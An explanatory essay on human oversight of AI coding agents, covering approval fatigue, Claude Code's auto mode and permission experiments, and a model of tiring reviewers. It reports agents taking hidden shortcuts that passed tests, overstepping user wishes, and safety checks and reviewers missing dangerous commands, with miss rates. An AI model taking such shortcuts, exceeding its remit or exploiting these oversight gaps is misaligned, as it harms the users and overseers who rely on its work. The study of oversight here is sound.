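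Besides approving requests, a supervisor may have to read what the agent did. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test in which five cooperating agents looked for the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

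People may also notice errors late or not at all. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. In another task, an agent that mixed up two programming languages' ways of counting could attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph would still look plausible.

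People may not agree on which actions are risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compiled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately borderline, such as installing a software package. Three AI personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, sorted the actions into safe, needing approval, and forbidden. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but a company still has to decide what counts as a dangerous action before it can measure how many its reviewers miss.

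### More agents for each person

Demand on the people who review AI agents' work is growing. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed.

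Better tools for supervising agents can lead each person to run more of them. In a user study of one such tool, *ParallelPilot* (2026), the average number of agents people used rose from 2.31 to 3.25, as the law of stretched systems would predict. The increase alone doesn't show whether people still checked each agent's work as well as before.

The fan-out formula can give a rough ceiling on how many agents one person can supervise, but it has to include repeated reviews. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. Some said they had to review all the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. Suppose an agent works for 50 minutes and its output takes ten minutes to review. Without corrections, one person could supervise six agents (60 ÷ 10). Now suppose that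 after half of all reviews, the agent spends five minutes on a correction and the developer does another full review. Each task then needs two reviews and one correction on average, so the cycle lasts 75 minutes, 20 of which are review. The ceiling falls to 3.75 agents (75 ÷ 20), and the developer would have no time for anything else. These figures are invented, but corrections are common. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts.

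### When approval becomes a habit

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without examining them after receiving too many. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default prompted users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

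Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone can't show this, because if 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will also approve 97. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more suggestive. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is a different judgement from deciding that a command is dangerous.

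Requiring approval for nearly everything had led many users to disable the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

According to Blockchain News, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong.

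This could be a sensible way to use limited attention, but the figures don't show that it catches more errors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reproduced by the Greek Courier, notes that some users may simply be changing default settings they dislike. When an agent no longer stops for permission, users also have to interrupt it in cases where they would once have clicked "reject". They can do so only if they notice a problem, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely watched their agents work. Some relied on hints such as an unusually long run. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the interviewers did, so habits elsewhere may differ. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) also found that users of five of the 30 agents it examined could not easily step in until the agent had finished.

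### Testing people with a dangerous command

Anthropic has also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

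Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic's automated check, a program that classifies each action as safe or dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

A second safeguard is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. These reviewers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so adding them to the check would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

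People who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this difference, but it can explain only a small part of the failure, because even the people who saw the command early failed to block it about 83% of the time. A limit of, for example, 20 prompts per session would have left detection at about 17%. These reviewers also needed a better reason to read the prompt, or a prompt that made the danger easier to see.

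Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison. The testers also had little at stake, since the code wasn't theirs and no real system could break. Developers protecting their own company's database would probably be more careful. The experiment is therefore better evidence that routine approval can fail badly than that it fails 86% of the time in ordinary work.

### What people miss in longer outputs

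Checking an agent's finished work can take several minutes and still fail, whereas a permission prompt takes seconds to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first had 12 people supervise three web tasks at the same time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. Nobody supervised the tasks one at a time for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much divided attention contributed to these errors.

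In a later experiment, 12 other people judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct. Each person checked four answers with the usual display, which showed a long list of steps and screenshots, and four with an improved display. The improved display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant evidence. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Usual display | Improved display |
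|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People made 48 judgements with each display, so the difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. The improved display saved time but didn't help people find more errors, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. The green ticks may have contributed, since the display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent wrongly concluded that it was.

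A company that measured only review time would conclude that the better display let each person supervise more agents. The results are rough because the study had so few participants, but they are a good reason to test error detection before raising anyone's limit.

Agent-written code can be just as misleading. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people used a coding agent to write short functions, some with a defect. Blatant defects made the supplied tests fail, while silent ones passed the tests but broke a less obvious requirement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a controlled study of this kind, in which the 36 participants were confident even when they missed silent defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the particular fault. More review time would have helped them only if they had used it differently.

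### Turan's model of a reviewer who tires

If reviewers get worse as requests accumulate, sending them more requests could make a system less safe. Turan built a simple model to explore this. An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows those below a threshold, and sends the rest to a person. The person is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches a minimum of 20%:

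reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews − capacity)

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. At the 45th, the chance of catching one is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 60%, and from the 65th onwards it is 20%.

Turan applied the model to the 125 actions described earlier and varied the threshold. A low threshold sends nearly every action to the reviewer, who gets tired, while a high one lets the guard approve more dangerous actions without review. The table compares the threshold that let the fewest dangerous actions through with sending every action to the reviewer.

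| Capacity | Share of actions sent at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who receives all 125 actions handles 61 of them at the lowest reliability. Sending only 80 actions (64%) cuts that number to 16. The guard then approves some dangerous actions without human review, but the reviewer's better performance on the rest more than makes up for this.

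This is a simulation, and Turan says the shape of the result follows from assuming that the reviewer tires. Turan did not fit the reviewer's capacity or rate of decline to real people. The 125 actions are also a small and unusually hard set. Turan alone decided which were dangerous and counted 83, including 52 that only needed approval. These results don't justify a company setting its own limit at 25 reviews or 64% of actions.

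The reviewer in the model also never takes a break or hands over to anyone. If five people, each with a capacity of 25, shared the 125 actions equally, none would exceed their capacity and, in the model, they would catch everything. The result therefore shows the danger of sending too many actions to one person, not of a large total amount of review.

Turan's least realistic assumption is that the reviewer starts out perfectly reliable. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session and 5% later, so even at the start they caught less than Turan's reviewer does at the end. For people like them, how they examine each request matters much more than how many requests they get.

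### Fewer and better-chosen reviews

Automated checks reduce approval requests the most. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which relies on such a check, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions go through a fast filter, and a slower program examines whatever the filter flags. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

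Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the two stages together also missed more dangerous actions. They let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

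In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the check did not cover file edits.

Anthropic later analyzed sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of this gap. The developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval doesn't work, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and he asks for more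 independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

The requests that remain can be easier to judge if they show what an action would do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a command in an isolated copy of the environment and reports the changes. In one case, a user asked for a routine database update, but the command would also have deleted three tables. The approver blocked it because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The typical report was 0.9 kilobytes long, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record. The approver in these tests was an AI model. A person has even more to gain from reading less, but the benefit to people is still unproven.

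Reviewing a plan takes less time than reviewing each step, and Anthropic's figures suggest that people give plans more thought. But some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated a good plan as proof of good work. This is risky because an agent may not follow the plan. In the fruit fly case, the expected plan was sound, but the agent skipped a step when carrying it out. A company that reviews plans therefore needs a separate check that the agent followed them, such as comparing the planned steps with the record of what it did.

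Another choice is which work a person should review. When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The engineer who runs three or four sessions at once goes back to reviewing each item when the work affects other teams. Rules like these are easier to apply than a risk score, because people can agree that a change affects customers even if they disagree about how dangerous it is.

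Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A company choosing between agents should therefore measure how much review each one requires before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

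Adding reviewers can also help, particularly if they work independently. If two people each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). The second reviewer adds much less if both rely on the same misleading summary. The company can measure this by planting test cases, and can do so safely during real work with Anthropic's method of changing only the text of a prompt.

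### Does reviewing wear down the reviewer?

Sending supervisors fewer requests may not be enough if supervising agents gradually makes people worse at the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As in Bainbridge's irony of automation, judging an agent's work takes skills that people maintain by doing the work themselves, and they lose that practice when they hand the work over to the agent.

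Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger, one that Bainbridge's process plants did not have. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge agents by whether users approve of their work. A tired reviewer may approve anything that sounds confident. If developers treat those approvals as success, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review rarer still. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it in a deployed system.

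They recommend several changes to the work itself:

- Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The agent completes a logical unit of work before asking for review, and software checks whatever doesn't need human judgement.
- Reviewers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the work without AI.
- Companies plant known errors, and respond to misses with a break, a change of task or more training.
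- The person who reviews the work is not someone who benefits from its approval.

They also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, but acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, as the improved display did in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on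 progress nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, makes a similar case and proposes asking whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. This test is useful because a company can run it, for instance by having reviewers complete a few tasks unaided each quarter.

The evidence for a lasting decline is weaker than the evidence for missed errors. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into automation and AI use in general, including an essay-writing study they describe as initial evidence. They also cite developers' accounts of dull, tiring supervision, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it doesn't show that months of reviewing erode a person's skill.

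Supporters of selective review can reply that approving hundreds of routine commands preserves very little skill. People who rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands provided little protection, and an automated check that stops 89% lets them concentrate on plans and consequential changes. Mitchell and colleagues also want fewer, better-chosen requests and automated checks, so the two sides agree on much of the remedy but disagree about whether it is sufficient.

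Selective review is probably enough for routine, reversible commands, because the automated check does better than people did and a miss is recoverable. Selective review is harder to defend for irreversible actions and for long outputs with silent errors. The check still lets some dangerous actions through, and a reviewer who sees only rare, difficult cases needs the expertise that Mitchell and colleagues expect to fade. A company that relies on people for those cases should give them time to examine each one and regular practice at the underlying work. It should also plant errors to test whether they still catch what the check misses.
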